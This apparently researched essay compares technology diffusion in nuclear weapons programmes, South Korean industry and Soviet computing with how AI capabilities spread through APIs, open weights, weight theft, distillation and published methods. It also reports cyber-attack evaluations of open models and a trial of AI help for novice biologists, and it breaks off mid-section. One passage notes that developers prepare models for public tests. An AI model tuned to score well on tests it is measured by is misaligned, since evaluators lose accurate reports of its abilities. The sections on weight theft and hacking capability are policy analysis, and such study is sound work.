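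Gore seems to have been right about what countries could do, but only nine have nuclear weapons. Kemp points out that most countries able to build centrifuges, including Italy and Sweden, did not build a bomb. He concludes that governments should put less effort into restricting technology and more into addressing the reasons states want nuclear weapons, such as fear of their neighbours or a desire for status.

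He does not want to abolish the controls. They make it harder to build high-performance centrifuges and to produce fissile material by other methods, and they add to the difficulties of badly organised programmes. They also slow a country down by forcing it to develop what it might otherwise have bought.

But a country that makes its own parts is harder to monitor. Khan later sold centrifuge technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea, and their purchases helped expose them. American and British intelligence knew by 2000 that he was supplying Libya. In 2003 they followed a shipment of parts from the factory and had the ship carrying it to Libya intercepted. A small programme that buys little abroad leaves few such clues, and Kemp considers a secret centrifuge plant extremely difficult to detect.

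## Does copying or buying lead to the ability to invent?

Stolen centrifuge plans seem to have slowed Pakistan down, but a country that starts by copying or buying may still benefit later if it learns enough to design its own products.

The economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron argued in his 1952 essay *Economic Backwardness in Historical Perspective* that a country that industrialises late can take over methods that others spent decades developing, and that the further behind it is, the more there is to take. It can also start with the newest equipment. In his example, German blast furnaces soon became better than British ones, and by the early twentieth century the furnaces of southern Russia, a more backward region, were overtaking Germany's. Gerschenkron did not think this happened automatically. Latecomers lacked the private savings that had paid for British factories, so large banks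 had to provide the money in Germany and the state in Russia.

In the 1960s and 1970s, many Latin American scholars of the dependency school expected borrowing to keep poorer countries behind. They argued that a country that imports technology comes to rely on foreign firms for designs and parts, so its own engineers never do the work they would learn from. The leader also keeps developing new products, so if copying one takes seven years, a country that only copies will always be seven years behind. It can narrow the gap only by copying faster or by designing something before it has seen the leader's version.

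### South Korea: from assembly to design

South Korea is the best-known case of a country that learned by borrowing foreign technology. In *Imitation to Innovation* (1997), the management scholar Linsu Kim described how South Korean firms first assembled foreign products, then copied them and finally designed their own.

Hyundai Motor began in 1968 by assembling Ford Cortinas from imported kits. Ford supplied manuals and engineers, and Hyundai's staff learned to run an assembly line. In 1973, talks with Ford about a joint venture failed, and the government told car makers to develop a Korean model. Hyundai then bought the knowledge it needed for its model, the Pony, from several sources. It licensed an engine and gearbox from Mitsubishi, paid the Italian firm Italdesign to style the body and hired George Turnbull, a former British Leyland executive, to lead the project. According to Kim,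 five Hyundai engineers went to Turin to watch the Italians work. They shared a flat, where each evening they went over what they had learned, and they later formed the core of Hyundai's design department. The Pony went into production at the end of 1975.

Hyundai could now make a car, but it still could not design an engine. Mitsubishi was reluctant to license its newest engines, so in 1984 Hyundai set up its own engine research centre. It recruited Korean engineers with American experience and paid Ricardo, a British engineering consultancy, to work alongside them. The first prototypes broke one after another, and the team built more than 300 test engines before its Alpha engine went on sale in 1991. About ten years later, Mitsubishi and DaimlerChrysler agreed to base a shared engine on a Hyundai design.

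Samsung did more direct copying. In 1976 one of its engineers began taking apart American microwave ovens to learn how to make them. His first prototype melted when he switched it on, and Samsung had to buy the tube that generates the microwaves from Japan. When Samsung entered the market for memory chips in 1983, it licensed a design from the American company Micron. It set up one team in South Korea and another in California, where it could hire Korean-born engineers who had worked for American chip makers. The teams exchanged staff and competed with each other. Samsung's first chip came out about four years after the leaders', but by the early 1990s it was among the first companies to produce each new generation.

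Kim attributed this progress to firms' existing knowledge, which is part of their absorptive capacity, and to how hard they worked at learning. Managers often set seemingly impossible deadlines, and the government pressed firms to export, so their products had to satisfy foreign customers.

Kim mostly studied firms that succeeded, and South Korea also had good schools, cheap state credit and a protected home market. Comparing Hyundai with Daewoo Motor, another South Korean car maker, is more informative. General Motors owned half of the firm that became Daewoo Motor, which until the 1990s mainly built cars that GM companies had designed. Daewoo had a closer relationship with a leading car maker than Hyundai did, but it was slower to develop its own designs. Hyundai had to make more decisions itself, which may be why it learned more.

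### Soviet copies of the IBM System/360

The Soviet computer industry moved from original designs to copies. By the late 1960s, Soviet factories were making several kinds of computers that could not run one another's programs. Sergei Lebedev's BESM-6, one of these machines, could perform about a million operations a second, which was respectable by world standards. But the country had too few computers and little software for them.

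IBM announced the System/360 in 1964 as a family of computers of different sizes that could all run the same programs. In December 1969, Soviet officials decided to base their own family of computers, the Unified System, on the System/360 and to build it with their Eastern European allies. They chose IBM's design mainly because a huge amount of software had already been written for it. East German engineers had also begun copying the System/360 and could show that doing so was feasible.

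Lebedev and another leading designer, Bashir Rameev, preferred a partnership with the British company ICL. This would not have been independent invention either, since the ICL computer under discussion descended from an American machine that was largely compatible with IBM's. But Soviet engineers could have worked with the people who made the ICL computer.

Soviet components were different from IBM's, so the engineers designed their own circuits for machines that used the same instructions and could therefore run the same programs. The first Soviet model went into production in 1972, about seven years after IBM delivered its first System/360 and two years after IBM announced the successor. The programme still gave Soviet users much of what they needed. Factories in several countries made thousands of compatible computers, along with disk drives and other equipment that had been scarce, and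 users could finally exchange programs.

Most of the older Soviet civilian computer families ended in the 1970s, and a second programme copied American minicomputers. But some original design continued. The BESM-6 stayed in production until 1987, and Lebedev's institute went on to develop the Elbrus, a powerful computer with its own architecture, mainly for the military.

Historians disagree about whether copying caused the Soviet lag in computing. Boris Malinovsky, an engineer and later a historian of Soviet computing, considered the decision to copy a serious mistake that broke up strong design teams and tied the country to an ageing product. Viktor Przhiyalkovsky, later chief designer of the Unified System, argued that Soviet industry was already behind in components, disk drives and software, and that no Soviet-designed family of computers was ready to use instead.

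The Elbrus supports Przhiyalkovsky's view to some extent, because it was an original design but still came late and suffered from poor components. The Japanese companies Fujitsu and Hitachi also built IBM-compatible computers in the 1970s, and they became some of the world's strongest computer makers. They had better components and competed for customers, while a Soviet factory mainly had to meet its production plan. Copying IBM was therefore probably not the main cause of the Soviet lag. But it may have made recovery harder, because fewer Soviet engineers got to decide how a computer should work.

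### Does nuclear help produce nuclear weapons?

Cases such as Hyundai and the Unified System can't show how often borrowing works. Nuclear weapons allow a rough statistical test, because historians know fairly well which countries received help and which acquired a bomb.

In *Importing the Bomb*, Kroenig (2009) collected data on every country from 1945 to 2000. He counted help as "sensitive" if a capable state helped another country design or build a nuclear weapon, gave it a significant quantity of weapons-grade material, or helped it build plants to enrich uranium or extract plutonium. He left out research reactors, power reactors and scientific exchanges, and required at least two sources for each case. Twelve countries received sensitive help: China, Israel, Japan, Pakistan, Taiwan, Iraq, Brazil, Egypt, Iran, Algeria, Libya and North Korea. Of these, only China, Israel and Pakistan had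 acquired nuclear weapons by 2000, and North Korea tested one in 2006.

Kroenig used a Cox proportional-hazards model, which estimates how a factor changes the chance that an event will happen in a given year if it has not happened already. In simplified form, the equation is:

yearly risk = baseline risk × e^(b × help + other factors)

Here "help" is 1 for a country that has received sensitive assistance and 0 otherwise. The other factors include wealth, industry, military rivalries and alliances with nuclear powers. Kroenig estimated b at 2.093, which means that help multiplied the risk of acquiring a bomb by e^2.093, or about 8.1.

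| Countries compared | Number of countries | Risk with help, as a multiple of the risk without it | 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| All countries | 156 | 8.1 | 2.3 to 28 |
| Countries with a weapons programme | 18 | 4.4 | 1.1 to 17 |
| Recipients and similar non-recipients | 48 | 12.8 | 1.7 to 96 |

The ranges are calculated from Kroenig's standard errors and are very wide because so few countries have acquired nuclear weapons. His result remained statistically significant when he removed any one of China, Israel or Pakistan from the data, but not when he removed any two of them.

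A larger problem is that recipients differed from other countries before they received any help. Recipients were above Kroenig's threshold for industrial capacity in about 75 percent of their yearly observations, compared with 23 percent for other countries. They were also much more likely to have a military rival. Recipients might therefore have been more likely to build a bomb even without help. To account for this, Kroenig matched them with non-recipients that were similar in these respects. The last row of the table shows the result.

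But matching can correct only for measured differences. A government determined to have a bomb will look harder for help, and a supplier may prefer a partner that seems likely to succeed. The estimate falls by almost half when the comparison includes only countries with a weapons programme, which suggests that determination explains part of the effect. *Nuclear Assistance Does Not Cause Nuclear Proliferation*, a reanalysis of Kroenig's data by Bowen, Tariq and Weisfeiler, reports that his result disappears with broader measures of a country's capabilities. However, only nine countries acquired weapons in the whole period, so adding or removing one measure can easily change the result.

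In Kroenig's model, producing steel and having more than 5,000 megawatts of generating capacity multiplied a country's risk of acquiring a bomb by about 31. Help with ordinary research or power reactors did not make a bomb more likely, and in some versions of the model it made one less likely. Kroenig suggests that some countries may have accepted civilian technology in exchange for giving up weapons.

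### Can help slow a programme down?

Montgomery argued in *Stop Helping Me*, a largely statistical chapter published in 2013, that help can slow a nuclear programme. He found that countries which succeeded without assistance took less time than those which received it. His explanation is that imported equipment and designs can keep a country from developing the tacit knowledge it needs. They may also require materials and skills that the recipient lacks, or commit it to a technology that is too difficult.

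*The Nuclear Renaissance and International Security*, a Strategic Studies Quarterly review of the book containing the chapter, objects that Montgomery counted the Soviet Union, Britain and France as unassisted. The Soviets had stolen documents, the British had worked at Los Alamos, and several French scientists had taken part in the wartime project in Canada. Counting these countries as assisted would remove some of the fastest programmes from the unassisted group.

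Selection can also make help look less effective than it is. Montgomery himself points out that the countries that seek help are often the least able to use it. A weak programme that gets help may finish later than a strong one that does not, even if the help saved it several years.

Kroenig and Montgomery could both be right, because Kroenig asks whether help makes a country more likely to get a bomb at all, while Montgomery asks how quickly successful programmes produced one. A country could succeed only because it had help and still take longer than the Soviet Union or Britain did.

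### Pakistan, Libya and North Korea

Pakistan received some of the most extensive help on Kroenig's list. France began helping it with plutonium extraction in 1974. From 1981 to 1986, China supplied enrichment technology, highly enriched uranium and a weapon design, and Chinese technicians stayed until the enrichment plant was fully working. Kroenig believes that Pakistan would have had great difficulty designing its weapon without this help. Dennis, relying on press reports, thinks China's gift did very little to speed up the programme, because Pakistani engineers still had to learn how to build what was in the blueprints.

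Kroenig accepts that Pakistan assembled its first weapon in 1990, about eight years after the Chinese design is thought to have arrived. These dates do not show whether Chinese help saved time, because nobody knows how long Pakistan would have taken alone. Pakistan's own management also slowed the work. Montgomery describes damaging competition between its uranium and plutonium programmes and very little supervision of A. Q. Khan, the engineer who had stolen the centrifuge plans.

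Libya got much less from the help it bought. From 1997 Khan's network sold it centrifuges and a weapon design, and according to Dennis, Khan apparently promised a complete system for producing weapons. Dennis doubts that anyone in Libya could have used the system. Even if it had arrived, Libya would have depended on its supplier for the skills to assemble a bomb. Libya had installed only small groups of centrifuges when it gave up the programme in 2003. Khan later said that the Libyans and Iranians "didn't have the required infrastructure, the trained manpower or technical know-how". He had an interest in making his sales seem harmless, but what inspectors found in Libya is consistent with his account. Libya may also not have tried very hard, since its leaders may have wanted the programme partly as something to bargain away.

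North Korea bought from the same network and did much better. Montgomery notes that the country chose a more advanced Pakistani centrifuge than the one Libya and Iran started with, and that it was probably making the parts itself by 2009. It already had a nuclear industry, and its first bomb, in 2006, used plutonium from its own programme instead of uranium from centrifuges. Khan's network therefore did little to speed up North Korea's first test, but the country could turn what it bought into its own industry.

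### When does copying teach?

Copying seems to teach most when the people copying already know something about the field. North Korea could learn from the Pakistani centrifuge because it had people who could manufacture it, and Andrei Tupolev's bureau had designed bombers for years before it copied the B-29. If this knowledge is missing, a supplier can provide some of it by working beside the recipient's engineers, as France did for Israel from 1959 to 1965. According to Kroenig, France built a reactor and a plutonium plant, trained Israeli scientists and let Israeli observers attend its nuclear tests. Israel had its first weapon by 1967.

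The recipient's engineers also need to do the difficult work themselves. Hyundai bought its first car design in pieces from several firms and had to make them fit together, while Libya tried to buy a finished system. Repeated failure helps if the engineers can find out what went wrong, as Hyundai's did with more than 300 test engines. South Korean firms also had to satisfy foreign customers, while Soviet computer factories faced no such test because their customers had little choice.

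Learning to make a product does not necessarily teach people how to design the next one. A firm or country that wants to invent has to give some of its engineers original problems before it needs the solutions, even though buying another foreign design would be quicker. China did this with the jet engines for its J-20 fighter.

A supplier's refusal to share technology can force a recipient to design its own. Mitsubishi's reluctance to share its newest engines pushed Hyundai to design one, but by then Hyundai had been making Mitsubishi engines for nearly a decade. Egypt asked the Soviet Union and then China for nuclear help in the 1960s, and both refused. Egypt had far less experience to build on than Hyundai and never produced a bomb, though it also had political reasons to stop trying.

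## Which route is it when an actor obtains an AI capability?

An actor that wants an AI capability has more options than Egypt did when it sought nuclear help. It can pay for access to a model, download one for free, steal one or train its own. Most actors that obtain a capability adopt it. A smaller number copy it, and hardly any developer works completely independently, because AI researchers have published so much.

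### How a trained model differs from an aircraft or a bomb

A copy of a model's weights is identical to the original, so it performs just as well even if its new owner knows nothing about how the developer trained the model. The Soviet engineers who copied the B-29 had to find substitute materials, which someone copying a file does not need to do. The weights of Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, take up 1.4 terabytes, according to the news site Forkast. A connection of one gigabit per second can transfer them in just over three hours.

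Running the model takes chips. An Nvidia H200, a common data-centre chip, has 141 gigabytes of memory, so it takes about ten of them just to hold Kimi K3's weights. Users can rent such chips. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) downloaded the weights of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran them on cloud servers without needing the developer's help. But chips wear out and go out of date, so an actor that depends on nobody for its model may still depend on a chip maker or a cloud company.

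Users can also change a model without understanding it. In fine-tuning, a developer trains a model further on examples of the behaviour they want. The training program measures the error at each step and adjusts the weights to reduce it, so the developer does not need to know what any particular weight does. By contrast, a Soviet engineer who wanted to change the thickness of a part in the B-29 had to know what load it carried. The students who improved Maxime Derex's wheel had an advantage similar to the developer's, since every attempt gave them a quick and accurate score.

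Even the original makers cannot fully explain how their model works. They understand the training program they wrote, but that program set the model's weights, and nobody can say what most of those billions of numbers contribute to an answer. Researchers have traced some behaviours to particular patterns inside models, but their account is far from complete. Developers know more about training. For example, they can predict roughly how much a model's errors will fall with more data and computation, but not exactly which new skills it will gain. Their partial understanding is a little like the Hadza bow makers' understanding of bows.

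### Five ways to obtain a model

Two of the three tests therefore need adjusting for AI. An actor that holds the weights can duplicate the file, so a better test of whether it can "make another" is whether it could train a model of similar ability if every copy of the weights disappeared. Nobody can fully explain the weights, so the "explain the design" test should apply to the training method. An actor passes if it can predict the effects of changing the data, the size of the model or the way it trains.

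| How the actor obtains the model | Can it use the model? | Can it train another? | Can it explain the training method well enough to change it? | Route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pays for API access | Yes, on the owner's terms | No | No | Adoption |
| Downloads open weights | Yes, with enough chips | Usually not | Usually not | Adoption |
| Steals weights | Yes, with enough chips | Usually not | Usually not | Adoption |
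| Trains on another model's outputs | Yes | Yes, while it can get outputs | In part | Copying |
| Trains from published or leaked methods | Yes | Yes, with enough chips and data | Often | Copying, moving towards invention |

The entries describe what each method gives the actor, regardless of what the actor could already do. For example, a leading developer that downloads a rival's weights could already train its own model.

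Stealing a model's weights counts as adoption because the thief ends up with much the same thing as someone who downloads an open-weight model. The thief learns some of the design, since running a model requires knowing how its layers fit together. But the weights do not include the training data or a record of failed experiments. Stolen weapon drawings usually lack such a record too.

Distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs, is a form of copying. The developer needs engineers who can train a model, but it can reproduce an ability without knowing how the first developer produced it.

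A developer that works from published or leaked methods also starts by copying, much as the Soviet bomb designers did with Klaus Fuchs's description of the American bomb. Papers often omit details of the data and of what went wrong, so the developer has to fill the gaps with its own experiments. By the end, its engineers may understand the method as well as its inventors do.

One model can involve several routes. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at the software company Graphistry suggested Z.ai had distilled GLM-5.2 from two American models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. This is unproven, and Z.ai did not respond to a request for comment. If it is true, Z.ai copied some of GLM-5.2's abilities from the American models, and a company that then downloaded GLM-5.2 adopted them.

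The five methods also leave actors in different positions if the supplier cuts them off, or when a better model appears.

| How the actor obtained the model | If the supplier cuts it off | When the next generation appears |
|---|---|---|
| API access | It loses the model at once and has to find another supplier | It can use the new model as soon as the owner sells access |
| Open weights | It keeps the model | It gets the new model only if the developer releases the weights |
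| Stolen weights | It keeps the model, as it never had the owner's support | It has to steal again or fall behind |
| Another model's outputs | It keeps its own model but loses its source of new examples | It needs outputs from the new model and another training run |
| Published or leaked methods | It keeps its model and its skills | It can try to work out what has changed |

API customers get new models first but are in the weakest position in a dispute, while people who download weights wait longer but are in a stronger position. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models for dangerous abilities, notes in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that a developer cannot withdraw or change an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. Weights also do not wear out, whereas Iran had to strip some of its F-14s for parts to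 keep the others flying.

A developer can still stop publishing the weights of its new models. The research organisation Epoch AI lists Meta's Llama models as having open weights, but it lists Muse Spark, which Meta released in April 2026, as available only through an API. A company that had built its products on Llama could keep using Llama indefinitely, but it could not download Muse Spark.

### How other developers caught up with GPT-3

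Ben Cottier's 2022 study for Rethink Priorities, *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, examines how models like GPT-3 spread after OpenAI published its GPT-3 paper in May 2020. The nine models it covers are now very old for the field, but the study is still useful because it looks closely at what helped and hindered each developer.

Cottier considered four mechanisms by which AI capabilities spread. In open publication, the owner makes a model, its data or its code public, and publishing a model lets others adopt it. In replication, which is copying from plans, another developer trains a new model with the same architecture and gets within 2 percent of the original's performance. In incremental research, which falls somewhere between copying and invention, a developer makes a small change to an existing method and produces something comparable or better. The fourth mechanism,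 multiple discovery, is independent invention. Cottier left out theft because it did not seem to have played any part so far.

The first successful replication of GPT-3, Meta's OPT-175B, took 23 months and was published in May 2022. EleutherAI, an independent group of researchers, had also tried but managed only a much smaller model. But DeepMind, Google's sister company, had already produced a better model, Gopher, within seven months of the GPT-3 paper, though it kept the result to itself for about a year.

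Cottier's estimates suggest that Meta spent far less than OpenAI had:

| | GPT-3 (2020) | OPT-175B (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Computation for the final training run | $12 million (90 percent interval $5–33 million) | $1.7 million ($1.5–2.3 million) |
| Computation including experiments and failed attempts | $49 million ($15–130 million) | $6 million ($4–10 million) |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

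Meta's final training run cost about a seventh as much as OpenAI's, while the imitators Edwin Mansfield studied spent about 65 percent of the innovator's cost on average. But only part of Meta's saving came from following OpenAI. Meta's chips were up to six times as efficient as the ones OpenAI had used, and OpenAI could also have bought them by 2022. Meta also benefited from software and methods that other developers had published in the meantime.

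Access to computation was the main obstacle for the developers Cottier studied, followed by finding people with the right experience. He estimated that computation cost on average about 16 times as much as labour, with an interval of 3 to 81 times. Money could partly make up for a lack of skill. Cottier thought only the top three to seven laboratories could have replicated GPT-3 with about $2 million for computation. With about $10 million, a developer could afford more mistakes, and four people with two years of relevant experience between them might have been enough.

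Publicity about what GPT-3 could do helped other developers the most. DeepMind and Google already had the chips, data and engineers to build a similar model. Cottier concluded that they had not been convinced that such models would be so useful, or that making them larger would improve them so predictably. This resembles stimulus diffusion, although the GPT-3 paper also explained much of the method. Developers with less money benefited from donated computation and free software for training large models. Cottier calls this sort of effect a "diffusion cascade", in which the spread of tools, data and smaller models makes it easier to reproduce a model whose weights are private.

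Cottier also estimated that if OpenAI had published nothing, somebody else would have taken another six months to either develop a model with GPT-3's abilities or discover the scaling laws behind it, the formulas that relate a model's performance to its size, data and computation. His 90 percent interval runs from one month to 18 months, so it is unclear whether secrecy would have gained OpenAI much time. The estimate is a judgement about something that did not happen, and Gopher's development can't be used to check it because DeepMind produced Gopher after the GPT-3 paper appeared.

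Once a few developers had published the weights of large language models, using one took far fewer resources than training one. Cottier estimated in 2022 that a strong computer science graduate could learn to run BLOOM, an open-weight model similar in size to GPT-3, with about three months' effort. Generating 150 million words would cost about $240 of computation. Buying as many words through OpenAI's API would cost about $4,000 but require almost no skill. He thought hundreds to thousands of people had the means to run a model like GPT-3 themselves, while only well-funded companies and their partners had trained one.

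### How far behind are open-weight models in 2026?

The strongest open-weight models now come mainly from Chinese developers, so estimates of how far open models lag largely measure the lag of Chinese models. Some Chinese models are closed, however, such as Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus, which is available only through an API. Researchers usually estimate the lag by finding the leading closed model that an open one roughly matches and counting the time between their release dates. Epoch AI and AISI both published such figures in mid-2026, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* adds some from September and October.

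| Source | Open model | What the tests cover | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | The best available from January to May 2026 | Many subjects combined | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Many subjects combined | About 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | About 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Long simulated attacks | Just under 7 months |
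| Epoch AI | Leading open models, September 2026 | Understanding photographs of furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

Part of the variation comes from the rule for deciding when an open model has caught up. Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one score and recalculates it many times from random samples of those results. In its main figure, Epoch AI counts an open model as having caught up if it beats the closed one in at least 5 percent of these recalculations. This rule is lenient because the open model fails only if the closed one is clearly better. When Epoch AI required the open model to have the higher score, the average lag rose from four months to six.

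How far behind a model appears also depends on the skill being tested. AISI's short tasks each call for a particular hacking skill. Its long test is a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 did relatively worse on the long attack. AISI considers this weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind, and it cannot tell whether the model lacked a hacking skill or lost track of a long plan. Estimates for DeepSeek V4 Pro, another Chinese model, also vary by test. AISI put it five months behind on the short hacking tasks, while Signal and Syntax reports that CAISI put it about eight months behind across several subjects.

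Developers can also prepare their models for public tests. Epoch AI finds that open models tend to do worse on private tests, which suggests that their developers have worked harder on the public ones. CAISI's results are consistent with this. On a public test of fixing software, GLM-5.2 scored 75 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 81 percent. On CAISI's own private test, which involves translating programs into another computer language, GLM-5.2 scored 42 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent. The gap may be wider on the private test because that test is better at separating strong models, but GLM-5.2 also did much worse on it than Opus 4.6, which it had matched at hacking.

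A lag measured in this way also gives only the age of the closed model that an open one has matched, not how long the open model's successors will take to match today's best. Using an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, the blogger yaroslavvb (2026) calculated in *How far behind is open-source AI?* that GLM-5.2 matched a closed model only 3.4 months older. But GLM-5.2 scored 51 on that index, and the best closed model at the time scored 60. Closed developers also keep some of their strongest models private, which makes the lag look shorter than it is.

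The remaining gap can be large. In July 2026, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* found that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the 32-step attack on average. GLM-5.2 had reached step 11, and the best American models averaged 28.5. In a separate test with 41 software flaws, Kimi K3 never took full control of the program, while the best models did so with about 20 of the flaws.

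It is unclear whether the lag is growing or shrinking. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* estimates that an open model took more than a year to match GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Open developers responded faster to OpenAI's o1-preview, the first of a new kind of model that works through a problem at length before answering. DeepSeek-R1 came four months later, though it was not quite as good. Epoch AI's average lag was three months for 2023 to October 2025 and four months for early 2026. For hacking, AISI found that the lag shrank from 6–10 months for most of 2025 to 4–7 months in 2026. Epoch AI's October figure for hacking is at the upper end of AISI's newer range. With so few leading models, one strong release on either side can move these figures by several months.

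The lag is also more informative about developers than about most users of their models. Z.ai, which was worth about $65 billion in July 2026 according to CAISI, needed months to match an American model. A much less capable actor could then download Z.ai's model on the day of its release.

### Access to a model without practical skill

In the hacking tests, Kimi K3 did the work itself. It completed the entire simulated attack in one of its ten attempts, on a network with no defenders, so somebody who can run the model gets at least some of that ability directly. For work that needs a person's hands and judgement, a model can only give advice.

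Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested how much such advice helps beginners in a laboratory. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI and 77 to use it with the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Both groups first received four hours of training in using such models. From June to August 2025 they had 39 four-hour sessions to work on five laboratory tasks. Nobody taught them how to do the tasks, and the staff who judged the results did not know which group each participant was in.

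The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 percent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The group with AI had a higher success rate on four of the five individual tasks. The largest difference, 69 percent with AI and 55 percent without, was just short of statistically significant. Participants with AI also tended to get further through the tasks they did not finish.

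Hong and colleagues then combined results from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95 percent interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with anything from a modest drop to a large increase in the chance of success. They had not planned this analysis before the trial, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

The participants' experience suggests why the models did not help more. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, perhaps because a video can show a movement that is hard to describe. The models also gave some wrong answers, and beginners often cannot recognise these or do not know what to ask next. This fits Cohen and Levinthal's theory that people need some related knowledge to use new information. However, more than half of the group without AI succeeded at a task that the researchers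 had expected to be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor. Some tacit knowledge may be easier to gain alone than specialists think.

The trial was too small to rule out a substantial benefit. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. Because so few people in either group finished the core tasks, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Some tasks were also simpler than real laboratory work, and participants were given a fully equipped laboratory and the materials they needed. The trial therefore provides little evidence about whether AI could help a beginner set up a laboratory and carry out a whole project.

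The models have also improved since the trial by Hong and colleagues. Most participants' sessions took place before GPT-5 became available on day 28, and by April 2026 OpenAI had released GPT-5.5, which scores about eight points higher than GPT-5 on Epoch AI's index. A newer model might give fewer wrong answers, and people with more practice might get better advice from it. But in the trial, participants who used the models more were not clearly more successful at the only task with enough successes to check.

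## How far does training on another model's outputs carry a developer?

Distillation lets a developer copy some of the abilities of a model whose weights it cannot get. How much it can copy depends on how much of the other model's reasoning it can see and how good its own model already is. Researchers have measured this with models they trained themselves. But outsiders can check little of the evidence when American companies and agencies accuse Chinese developers of distillation.

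### Distillation in its original form

Distillation began as a way to make smaller, cheaper versions of large models. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, trained a small "student" network to match the probabilities that a large "teacher" network gave to every possible answer. For a photograph of a BMW, a teacher may give "BMW" almost all of the probability but still give "garbage truck" much more than "carrot". These probabilities carry information about which things look alike that the label "BMW" alone does not.

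The network computes a score, z, for each option and converts the scores into probabilities. For option i, the probability q is:

qᵢ = e^(zᵢ/T) / (sum of e^(zⱼ/T) over all options j)

T is called the temperature and is normally 1. Raising it makes the probabilities more even, or "softer". Suppose the teacher gives three options scores of 10, 4 and 0:

| Option | Teacher's score | Label only | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 5 |
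|---|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | 10 | 100% | 99.75% | 69.6% |
| Garbage truck | 4 | 0% | 0.25% | 21.0% |
| Carrot | 0 | 0% | 0.005% | 9.4% |

Suppose a student model correctly identifies the BMW but gives the truck and the carrot the same low probability. Its probability for the carrot is off by only about 0.1 percentage points at a temperature of 1, so training hardly corrects it. The error grows to about 8 points at a temperature of 5, which gives training much more to correct. After training, the student goes back to a temperature of 1.

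Hinton and colleagues tried this on a standard test of 10,000 handwritten digits. The larger teacher network misclassified 67 of them. A smaller network trained in the ordinary way misclassified 146, but one that also learned to match the teacher's softened probabilities misclassified only 74. In another trial, they removed every 3 from the smaller network's training examples. After they corrected its tendency to answer "3" too rarely, it recognised 98.6 percent of the 3s in the test. It had learned about 3s from the small probabilities that the teacher assigned to "3" for images of other digits.

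### Training on answers alone

At each step, a language model gives every possible next word, or piece of a word, a probability and then picks one. The model's owner can see these probabilities, but a customer normally gets only the finished text. A developer that wants to distil someone else's model therefore collects many questions, sends them to that model (the teacher) and keeps the best answers. It then fine-tunes its own model (the student) to predict those answers word by word. It may also use the teacher to grade the student's answers.

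Training on a model's outputs passes on less than having its weights would. The text shows which word the original model picked but not how probable the alternatives were. The developer could repeat a question to find the common alternatives, but one with a probability of one in a million would turn up only about once in a million tries. The answers also cover only the questions the developer asked. Recent models write out long reasoning before they answer a hard question, and a new model can learn much more from this reasoning than from the final answer. But companies typically do not show users the full reasoning, according to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers.

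In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026), Helen Toner argued that a developer cannot use distillation to steal a model wholesale. Toner leads a technology policy centre at Georgetown University and used to sit on OpenAI's board. In her account, distillation lets a developer speed up or skip some steps in training its own model, but it still needs engineers, chips and a reasonably good model to start from.

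### The ChatGPT imitations of 2023

In early 2023, several groups fine-tuned small open-weight models on ChatGPT's answers and reported that the models nearly matched it. The makers of one, Vicuna, claimed it had 90 percent of ChatGPT's quality. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested these claims in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* by training models of 1.5 to 13 billion weights to imitate ChatGPT, using conversations with it that people had posted online.

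At first the results looked excellent. About 70 paid raters compared answers without knowing which model had written them, and they judged roughly 70 percent of the best imitation's answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. But when the researchers tested the models on factual questions, training on these conversations had made them worse:

| Training | Score of the 7-billion-weight model | Score of the 13-billion-weight model |
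|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 17 | 20 |
| Broad conversations with ChatGPT | 10 | 15 |
| 6,000 short factual questions and answers from ChatGPT | 22 | 27 |

ChatGPT itself scored 31. The imitation models had mostly learned its style. The original model wrote a list in 13 percent of the cases where ChatGPT did, and training raised this to 81 percent. Its answers also sounded far more confident after training, and raters who did not know the subject missed the mistakes.

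Narrow imitation worked much better. Training on the 6,000 factual examples closed 7 points of the 11-point gap between the larger model and ChatGPT. Gudibande and colleagues found that starting from a larger model improved general ability more than adding imitation data did, and they advised developers to build better models of their own.

The result applies mainly to the models of that time. The student models were small, and the broad training data was perhaps a thousandth of what the original models had learned from. ChatGPT in 2023 also did not write out the long reasoning that later models produce.

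### DeepSeek-R1 and its small students

The Chinese developer DeepSeek released a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, in January 2025. Its paper on the model, *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), describes two ways of teaching a model to reason, one of which is distillation.

The other is reinforcement learning, in which a model tries to solve problems and the training program rewards success. DeepSeek applied it to a large general model, DeepSeek-V3-Base. For each question, the model wrote 16 answers, and a program checked which were correct. The program then compared each answer's reward, r, with the rewards of the whole group:

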